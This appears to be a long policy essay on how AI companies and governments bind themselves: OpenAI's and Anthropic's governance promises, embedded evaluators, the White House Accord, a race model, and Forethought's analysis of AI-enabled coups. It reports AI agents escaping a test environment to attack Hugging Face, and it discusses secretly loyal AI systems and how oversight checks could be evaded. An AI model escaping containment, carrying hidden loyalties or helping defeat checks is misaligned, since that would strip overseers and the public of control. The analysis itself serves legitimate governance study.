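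| AGI clause in the Microsoft contract (2019) | End Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI | Either company, in court | Both companies together | They weakened it in 2025 and 2026 |
| OpenAI's restructuring conditions (2025) | Put the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Not OpenAI alone | A committee delayed two models; its role before a major incident is unknown |
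| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023) | Let trustees with no financial stake elect directors | The trustees | A large supermajority of shareholders | No public conflict yet |
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023) | Stop if safeguards fell behind the models | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Claude's rule on power (2026) | Refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power | Anthropic | Anthropic | No public test against Anthropic itself |
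| Embedded evaluators (2026) | Give outsiders the access of employees | Nobody, beyond the contracts | Each company | Anthropic gave one group broad access; OpenAI gave four groups much less |
| White House Accord (2026) | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Nobody | Any signatory | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

### OpenAI's early promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did, and to start helping that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge both the odds and the rival's values, so nobody else could decide when the promise applied.

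Keeping the promise in OpenAI's Charter required no sacrifice while AGI seemed remote, but today it could mean handing researchers and chips to Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two states require the company to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it would keep it.

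In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit, much as under a windfall clause. The cap was an easy promise to make, because an investment of $1 billion had to return $100 billion before it applied. By 2025 investors wanted ordinary shares. That March SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

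OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025 and gave the non-profit a large shareholding, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026 according to Not For Private Gain. In most futures the non-profit is better off with the shares, because it gains even if investors never reach the cap. But OpenAI gave up a promise that would have been worth more than the shares if the company became overwhelmingly successful. Nearly all further gains would then have gone to the non-profit, whereas now most would go to other shareholders, because the non-profit owns only about a quarter of the company.

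OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, was meant to keep AGI out of an investor's hands. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. This clause restrained Microsoft more than OpenAI, because OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by making the declaration. The clause lost most of its force once OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Under the terms of October 2025, an independent panel has to verify any declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they reach AGI. In April 2026 the companies also agreed that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would now have little effect.

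### Conditions OpenAI cannot drop alone

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would free its business from its non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is registered, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. After talking to both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025, and it eventually made 20 concessions.

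The most important concession is that when directors of the new company make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. The non-profit also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Someone outside OpenAI can enforce these conditions, unlike the Charter's promise.

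The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for information had held up other models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. The length of the delays and the reasons for them are not public, so it is hard to tell how much they hurt OpenAI.

A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings.

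The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff. Kolter was the only member of the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second such member within a year of the restructuring, but had not yet done so after ten months. The coalition opposed the restructuring and is not neutral, but OpenAI could answer most of its questions by publishing the committee's record.

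On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

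Part of the case rests on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. If a court agrees, a company's voluntary statements about safety could have legal consequences even without a contract. Bonta is requesting a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so the court-ordered changes and the loss of profits would matter far more. A win for the state might also lead companies to make fewer promises about safety.

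### Anthropic's trust and its abandoned pause

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. By April 2026 the trust's appointees held a majority of board seats, enough to dismiss a chief executive or refuse a launch. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore restrain management more easily than united investors. Investors would have most reason to unite against the trust if it blocked something very profitable, which it has not publicly done.

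Anthropic's pause pledge was easier to cancel. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of which outsiders review. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support the company's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and Anthropic's interpretation of the results. The old pledge would have required Anthropic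 to stop if it judged its safeguards inadequate, whereas a poor review of a Risk Report causes it only some embarrassment.

Commercial losses alone do not explain which promises Anthropic kept. The company dropped its pause pledge, but when the Trump administration began to punish it three days later for refusing to lift two restrictions on military use, it kept the restrictions. Refusing the Pentagon lost Anthropic customers but may have improved its reputation with its staff and the public, whereas a pause would have let rivals overtake it.

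### A rule its author can rewrite

Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution that tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. This is why Andy Hall, the political economist who in Free Systems compared the company to Frederick the Great, calls the document "enlightened absolutism, written down".

Hall adds that Anthropic could retrain Claude to approve of whatever Anthropic does. He thinks a real constitution would bind the company as well as its product. It would state which models need outside approval before release, who gives that approval, and whether an engineer can stop a launch while someone independent investigates. Besides the outside board he proposed, a trust, an insurer with a right to inspect the company, or a body like Meta's Oversight Board could enforce it. Hall finds the same weakness in OpenAI's Model Spec, but thinks OpenAI was wise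 not to call it a constitution.

Anthropic partly anticipates this criticism in the constitution. It explains that it chose the word "constitution" for what "constitutes" Claude's character and warns that the legal sense can mislead, which answers Hall's objection to the name. Anthropic also writes that it has internal mechanisms to keep its own official channels from training or using Claude harmfully, and that it wants to make these easier for outsiders to trust. Hall's objection about power remains, because Anthropic controls those mechanisms too.

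Even so, a rule the company can rewrite may offer some protection against insiders. A small group that wanted Claude's help in seizing power would first have to retrain the model, and colleagues might notice. England's ban on peacetime armies similarly forced a would-be tyrant to break a rule early. But this protection fails if the group already has a copy of the model without the rule, or if the company's leaders openly decide to change it.

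### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted very differently.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories defined in advance, and METR can then say publicly whether it thought they were justified. Ten days earlier, Anthropic was reportedly still seeking strict control over what evaluators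 published.

Another evaluator, SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody doing this job should have other significant business with the laboratory they evaluate.

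Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

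OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on the day California sued it. The four groups will have better access than the outside investigators who spent six days on site after the Hugging Face attack, but far less than an employee has. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, and OpenAI will choose which staff the team can approach. If anyone else contacts the team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages.

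Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the work but pointed out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

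Outsiders also depend on what staff are willing to tell them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, and rules about which employees evaluators may approach make it easier to say nothing.

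### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its new arrangements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed this document on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
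- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The National Law Review points out that the Accord contains no penalties, no supervising agency and no standards for who counts as an independent auditor. Companies do not have to publish the audits. The Accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds something serious, and the committee's independence will vary from company to company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect directors, so committee members who obstructed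 him might lose their seats.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA (2026). The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind, but there is no penalty for missing them.

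An earlier set of White House pledges shows how such promises can weaken when the government changes. In 2023 AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models and share information about risks. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep those promises. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Declining to comment doesn't mean a company broke its promises, and companies had made progress on several of them. But the Accord has a similar weakness, since the president who asked for it leaves office in January 2029.

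### Why audits may not slow a race

The Accord also leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering behind new models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches that point earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster research leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

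Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much safety a month's delay has to buy before a company will accept it. With his numbers, a company that slows down by a month loses about 0.25% of its expected payoff through waiting and another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. Its own delay achieves only a third of what all three companies could achieve together. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The general condition is

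V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is the reduction in cumulative hazard from a month's delay, which is close to the reduction in the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures the advantage of a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. If a common rule slowed all three companies equally, none would lose ground to the others, and delay would be worthwhile to them whenever V exceeded r, which is only 0.25%.

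When the three companies race, they use half their computing power for research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for them jointly, they do almost no research, finish in 69 months and run a risk of about 6%.

In the model, the Accord's audits can reduce risk only by making companies put more into safety. If the audits raised the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, research would become less dangerous. The companies would then raise research's share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from serving customers. The risk would fall to about 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

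Gan assumes that the Accord leaves speed alone, so the finding that it would not slow the race follows almost directly. A more informative question is how much of the added safety the companies would undo by going faster. Gan does not model how well auditors work, so the paper cannot show whether an auditor might find a dangerous system in time for directors to stop it.

Gan's numbers also bear on Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge. If one company cut its research to the jointly best level, its rivals would lower theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. By Gan's formulas (these two results are not in the paper), the slowing company's chance of the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. A selfish company would therefore not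 pause alone. But an 18-point reduction in risk is very large, so the model does not support the claim that a lone pause helps nobody.

OpenAI's two early promises would have affected the race more directly than the Accord does. If the prize were a third as large, the three companies would spend only about 8% of their computing power on research and the risk would be 49%, even with no rule on speed. A profit cap might shrink the prize this much if it were low enough and applied to every company. With two competitors instead of three, research would fall to 11% of computing power and the risk to 53%. The Charter's promise to stop competing could remove a competitor in this way, if OpenAI's chips and staff did not speed up the project it joined.

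These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk started at 25% instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4%. The model leaves out foreign rivals and the money companies earn from customers during the race.

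### Laws that companies cannot repeal

A law can bind every company at once, unlike a single company's promise. Anthropic could therefore abandon its own promise to pause and later, without contradicting itself, ask Congress to let a judge suspend its rivals' models as well as its own.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with certain federal or European standards as compliance with its own rules. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot repeal the law, but they write the frameworks they must follow, and a $1 million fine is small for companies of their size.

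A company that drafts its own legal duties has good reason to keep its broader promises in a document that no court will enforce. OpenAI, for example, already had a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document is narrower. It omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. It says that OpenAI "may" seek outside views, where the older policy provides for outside evaluations. It also applies largely to models OpenAI releases, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside the company.

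The voluntary policy did have some effect. When OpenAI's model Astra approached the critical level in cybersecurity, the company paused some of its training and testing. But it had promised to decide on safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level. It classified Astra as critical without having updated the policy, and was still working out the safeguards after its largest training run resumed on 28 August.

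Anthropic's draft federal bill avoids part of this problem by putting the thresholds in the statute and giving the decision to a judge. It would also override certain state laws. AI companies have long wanted Congress to override state laws, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in October 2025 that a moratorium on state rules could not get even 50 votes in the Senate. A company may therefore support a federal law to escape stricter state duties. Judging whether it is binding itself requires comparing the federal law with the state laws it would override.

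### What the companies gained

Most of these commitments immediately benefited those who made them. OpenAI accepted the conditions set by the attorneys general because it could not safely restructure without doing so. Amodei offered to admit evaluators after researchers left Anthropic with public warnings about the technology. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, Altman could hardly refuse to match that offer. Hall suggests that outside limits could help a company recruit, because many researchers fear that their work will give a few people too much power. OpenAI's founders expressed that fear in 2017.

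Companies can also use rules against competitors. Auditors, internal safety teams and board committees take a larger share of a small developer's income than of Google's. Hall thinks the first company to accept credible oversight could set the standard for the rest and make refusal embarrassing. That might be good for the public and still give the first company an advantage, since it would choose terms that suited it. The six signatories of the Accord also had reason to cooperate because a working system of self-policing gives them an argument against stricter laws.

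The evidence for insurance is much weaker. None of the promises in the table would give a company that fell behind access to the winner's models or a share of its profits. OpenAI wrote the Charter when it had good reason to think someone else would win, but the Charter promised help to a rival that was ahead, and no rival promised to help OpenAI. Such a clause would insure the companies that signed it only if at least two of them agreed that whoever fell behind would help the leader in return for a share of the leader's gains.

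## Whether officeholders can still expect to lose office

A founder can hope to run an AI company for life, but elected politicians serve limited terms. US presidents can be elected only twice, and every member of the House of Representatives faces an election every two years. The people who control a government's AI therefore normally expect somebody else to control it later, when they are ordinary citizens. If they let the police use AI to search everyone's messages, the next government can search theirs. This gives them the same selfish reason for restraint that Ramseyer saw behind independent courts, provided that elections continue and the government might lose them.

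AI could remove officeholders' expectation that they may lose office. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots that fully replace soldiers, though no army has such robots yet.

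### People who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy running. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Several commanders refused their orders, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Within hours, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law.

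Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing it or exposing it (the numbers are invented). The chance that all 20 go along is about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, that chance rises to 59%, and if they replace all 20, it rises to 100%.

But real soldiers don't decide independently. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. A plotter therefore tries to convince them that everyone else has already joined, which is why coups often begin at a radio station. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest hesitate. By the same logic, one commander's open refusal can show the others that the plot may fail.

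Davidson thinks a tenth of the systems in an automated army would also be enough if developers had trained the rest to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing would help whoever moved first, even though it looks like a cautious default.

Ordinary people can also make a country ungovernable after a coup. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with them. A ruler with enough AI workers could ignore a general strike and later replace even the people who had helped him.

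### Loyalty and access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. The most obvious is that AI systems in government or the army could be openly loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because war seems likely. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson says that under current US law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to obey the president.

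Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they have too few civilian officials. A president could use cheap AI labour to search every opponent's taxes, permits and old messages for offences, while leaving allies alone.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations, including systems the army eventually bought. A president could then lose control of his army to a supplier. So unless the loyalty was to him, even a president who never expected to lose an election would have reason to want outsiders to examine military AI for hidden loyalties.

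The remaining danger is that a few officials or executives get exclusive use of the most capable systems. They could hack an army's robots or secretly build their own. They could also remove checks on their power one at a time, as Venezuela's rulers did over many years, but with far better political and legal advice than their opponents have. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he called the number "very made up".

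### What an incumbent could cancel

The report proposes rules for how governments may use AI, technical measures to enforce the rules, and ways to give more people a say. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these. The last column of the table is an inference from the report's argument, not part of it.

| Proposed check | What it guards against | How an incumbent might escape it |
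|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that forbid certain uses | Systems loyal to one leader | Buy from a supplier that accepts fewer terms |
| Models that refuse illegal orders | Systems loyal to one leader | Demand an unrestricted copy, or change the law |
| Several officers share command of autonomous weapons | Systems loyal to one leader | Cancel the rule by order, unless Congress has made it law |
| Independent audits of models and training data | Secret loyalties | Deny auditors access on security grounds |
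| Several AI suppliers for the army | Secret loyalties | Merge AI development into one national project |
| Access for legislators, auditors and company staff | Exclusive access | Classify the best systems |

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect contract terms to last because a government cannot rewrite them alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can get round such terms by punishing the company and buying elsewhere. A president can also put pressure on a company's directors. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its members to do so. Six days earlier, the board had said it did not intend to bring him back.

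A check is harder to remove when removing it requires the cooperation of someone who would be worse off without it. Davidson suggests that one company's model could control a military robot while another company's model could shut the robot down. Companies could also give an outside body a copy of every model they deploy. A plotter could not delete that copy, and the outside body could test it for hidden loyalties years later, using better methods.

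Training models to follow the law works less well against a leader who already controls the legislature and the courts. Davidson proposes having a model predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That would stop the model from obeying a captured court, but someone has to decide during training what good faith means, and a leader could try to influence that decision too.

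The report adds that many leaders may be opportunists, who would seize power if they had an easy chance but would not work for years to get it. Even a check that a determined leader could remove would stop them. This seems right, and it is a reason to accept imperfect rules, though it gives little reassurance about the determined leaders who worry people most.

### Who is still uncertain

The report argues, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, that agreement is likely to be easier while nobody knows who could seize power. It claims that even very powerful leaders therefore have good reason to support these checks today.

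Moorhouse's numbers can be used to test this claim, although he did not use them this way. Suppose that, without checks, somebody will certainly use AI to take over the country. That person gets 10,000 units, and everyone else gets 1. With working checks, a president can expect to have 1,000 units after leaving office, counting money, status and safety. If he values units by their base-10 logarithm, having checks is worth 3 to him and having none is worth 4p, where p is his chance of being the one who takes over. He should therefore want checks unless he puts that chance above 75%.

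Few presidents could be so confident today, so the claim holds for cautious leaders, but much less well for those willing to gamble. A president who valued units in direct proportion to their number would refuse the checks once his chance passed 10%.

How he expects to fare after leaving office matters just as much. If he thinks his successors will prosecute him, he might value life out of office at only 10 units. Even the cautious president would then refuse checks once his chance of taking over passed 25%. Ukraine's politicians faced a similar problem when losing could land them in prison.

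The uncertainty is also very uneven. A president commands the army and can demand early use of new models, while a senator or a judge has almost no chance of taking over the country alone. Senators, judges, generals and the heads of rival companies should all want checks, and together they have a great deal of power, largely because a president needs their cooperation. Once AI systems can do their work, they will no longer be able to insist on those checks. The case for agreeing early therefore depends more on the power they still have than on the president's uncertainty about his own future.

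### Putting one's own side in charge

Fear of a coup can also make leaders want more power. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that a cynical leader would install allies to supervise AI companies, so that anyone who did seize power would be on the leader's side. Another replied that this would just be carrying out a coup before someone else did.

*Toward building deliberative digital media* calls this pattern the "subversion dilemma". It resembles an arms race, in which one country arms out of fear and frightens its neighbour into arming too. A party that puts loyal people in charge of military AI may see this as a precaution, while its opponents see preparations for a coup and plan to install their own people when they win.

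American voters could easily fall into this trap. For *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,200 people in two studies. Supporters of both parties valued things like free and fair elections. Yet Democrats thought the average Democrat valued them 56% more than the average Republican did in one study and 77% more in the other. Republicans thought the average Republican valued them 82% and 88% more than the average Democrat did.

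In the calculation above, such distrust makes a check less attractive. If the president thinks his opponents have a 50% chance of evading it, the check is worth 1.5 to him instead of 3, and he will refuse it once his own chance of taking over passes about 38%.

One reply in the online discussion was that only one small group can win a contest to install loyal people, so almost everyone who enters will lose. Alliances also break, and a supervisor who is loyal today may later keep the power for himself. This argument is good for anyone with a small chance of winning, but weaker for a sitting president, who makes many of the appointments and may think he can dismiss a disloyal ally in time.

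Public opinion offers limited protection. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that Americans of all political views overwhelmingly reject violations of democratic norms, but it also concluded that politicians can weaken democracy without public support. AI would make that easier, because a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

### What limits the US government now

The American government already uses frontier AI for some of its most sensitive work. According to Forethought, it reportedly used Claude in the raid on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro and to help choose targets in the war with Iran. An executive order also gives at least some agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

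Early access lets officials test a model and repair weaknesses in government systems before criminals get hold of it. A 30-day lead is a small advantage at the present pace of progress. But if AI research sped up until a month brought as much progress as a year does now, the same lead would give officials an advantage equal to a year of progress today. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose giving legislators and independent auditors access to dangerous capabilities as well, so that no single group has them alone.

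The rules on military use are limited. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but it has never clearly defined the phrase, and the department could rescind the directive at any time. Forethought adds that no rule deals specifically with general-purpose models in the military, even though such a model might one day command battalions. The companies that supply the models often cannot see how officials use them, because many contracts forbid the companies to keep any data.

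Congress has been considering stronger rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone.

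These limits are modest. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigned testing of the weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival Democratic proposals, although a politician who expects to lose office should want protection from surveillance most. The House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

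Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, drafted most of the Senate committee's language on AI, including limits on its military use, and the Republican majority accepted it. In July, Senate Democrats used the filibuster to keep the whole bill, including those limits, from reaching the floor. Chuck Schumer objected to the bill's total cost and to Trump's military action against Iran.

### What the midterm elections changed

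The elections of 3 November 2026 showed that an American governing party can still lose heavily and accept the result. Trump had warned that noncitizens would vote in large numbers and filed lawsuits in Alaska and California. When the results came in, he said he would accept them, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. He also promised to veto Democratic bills.

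Reed is now in line to chair the committee that approved his limits. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that if Congress does not finish the defence bill by 3 January, both versions expire and Democrats will start again. Republicans can settle for mild limits in December or face a new draft from Democrats. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, says its Democrats will put oversight of the Pentagon first. Democrats also plan to examine federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, according to Lau and colleagues.

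If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto of new limits. That is a lot, but the limits would have the best chance of surviving a veto as part of the defence bill, because members of both parties want it to pass. Congress overrode Trump's veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021.

Congress could also delay the limits until January 2029, when Trump has to leave office. Nobody knows which party will hold the presidency after him, so the law would restrain an unknown successor, much as Vermeule's delayed pay rises might benefit a member's rival. Trump would have less reason to veto it. But the government would have two more years to automate without limits, and officials could use that time to install systems that would be hard to remove.

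The elections also made losing power more dangerous for officials. Democrats may investigate Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Elon Musk, and have not ruled out impeaching Trump. Legislatures check governments through such investigations, and officials who broke the law should face them. But officials who expect to be investigated have more reason to try to keep power.

### Whether legislators think about opposition

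The Republican majority's acceptance of Reed's text in June looks like insurance because it came five months before the party lost the Senate, but there are simpler explanations. Part of the text repeats an existing Pentagon standard. Republicans may also have wanted to check the Pentagon immediately. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to do so after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Senators have openly used the insurance argument about the filibuster, but it is much harder to find in their debates about AI.

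Surveillance offers better evidence that politicians consider how government powers could be used against them, though they usually do so after they believe it has happened. As president in 2018, Trump signed an extension of a programme that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages, and some Americans' messages with them, without individual warrants. In April 2024, as a candidate, he told Congress to "KILL FISA", the law behind the programme, and claimed that officials had used it against him. To insure himself against such use, he would have had to seek the limit while he was still in office.

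In November 2025, the Republican-led Senate acted while it was strong to protect its members against a future government. Senators had learned that federal investigators obtained several Republican senators' call records in 2023, under President Biden. The Senate then added a provision to a spending law that let senators sue for at least $500,000 if investigators took their data without telling them. The provision covered only senators, and the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it.

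Voters are no more consistent. *It's Not Just Trump* found that Americans of both parties support violations of democratic norms more when their own side holds the presidency, and that this gap widened during both the Obama and Trump presidencies. This may be because people gradually forget what it was like to live under a president they opposed. If so, support for limits on AI should be strongest just after power changes hands, when the winning party's supporters still remember being out of power and the losing party's supporters have just lost it.

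A legislator may also support limits because voters want them. About seven in ten voters in November said Congress was not doing enough to check the president, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). That motive applies even to a politician in a safe seat, but it lasts only as long as voters care.

### Rulers who do not face elections

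China's leaders do not expect to lose an election, but they can still lose power. Deng Xiaoping and many of his colleagues had fallen in Mao Zedong's purges before they returned to run the country, so they knew from experience what one man's unchecked power could do to them. In 1982 they adopted a constitution that limited the president to two consecutive terms. The limit never covered the more important post of party leader. The legislature abolished the limit in 2018, which allowed Xi Jinping to begin a third term as president in 2023.

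Officials below Xi have much more reason to expect to lose power than he does. Zhou Yongkang once ran China's police and courts and sat on the party's top committee, but in 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison. Dictators have reason to fear their colleagues too. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that government insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

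Rivalry within the elite can therefore partly substitute for elections. A ruler who needs his generals and police chiefs has to leave them some security, and they have reason to stop any one person from controlling all the weapons. If he had AI systems loyal to him, he would no longer need them. Davidson considers China and Russia at very high risk because their leaders already have so much control. He sometimes finds the problem "a bit hopeless", but suggests that others who still have some power there could see the danger and act first.

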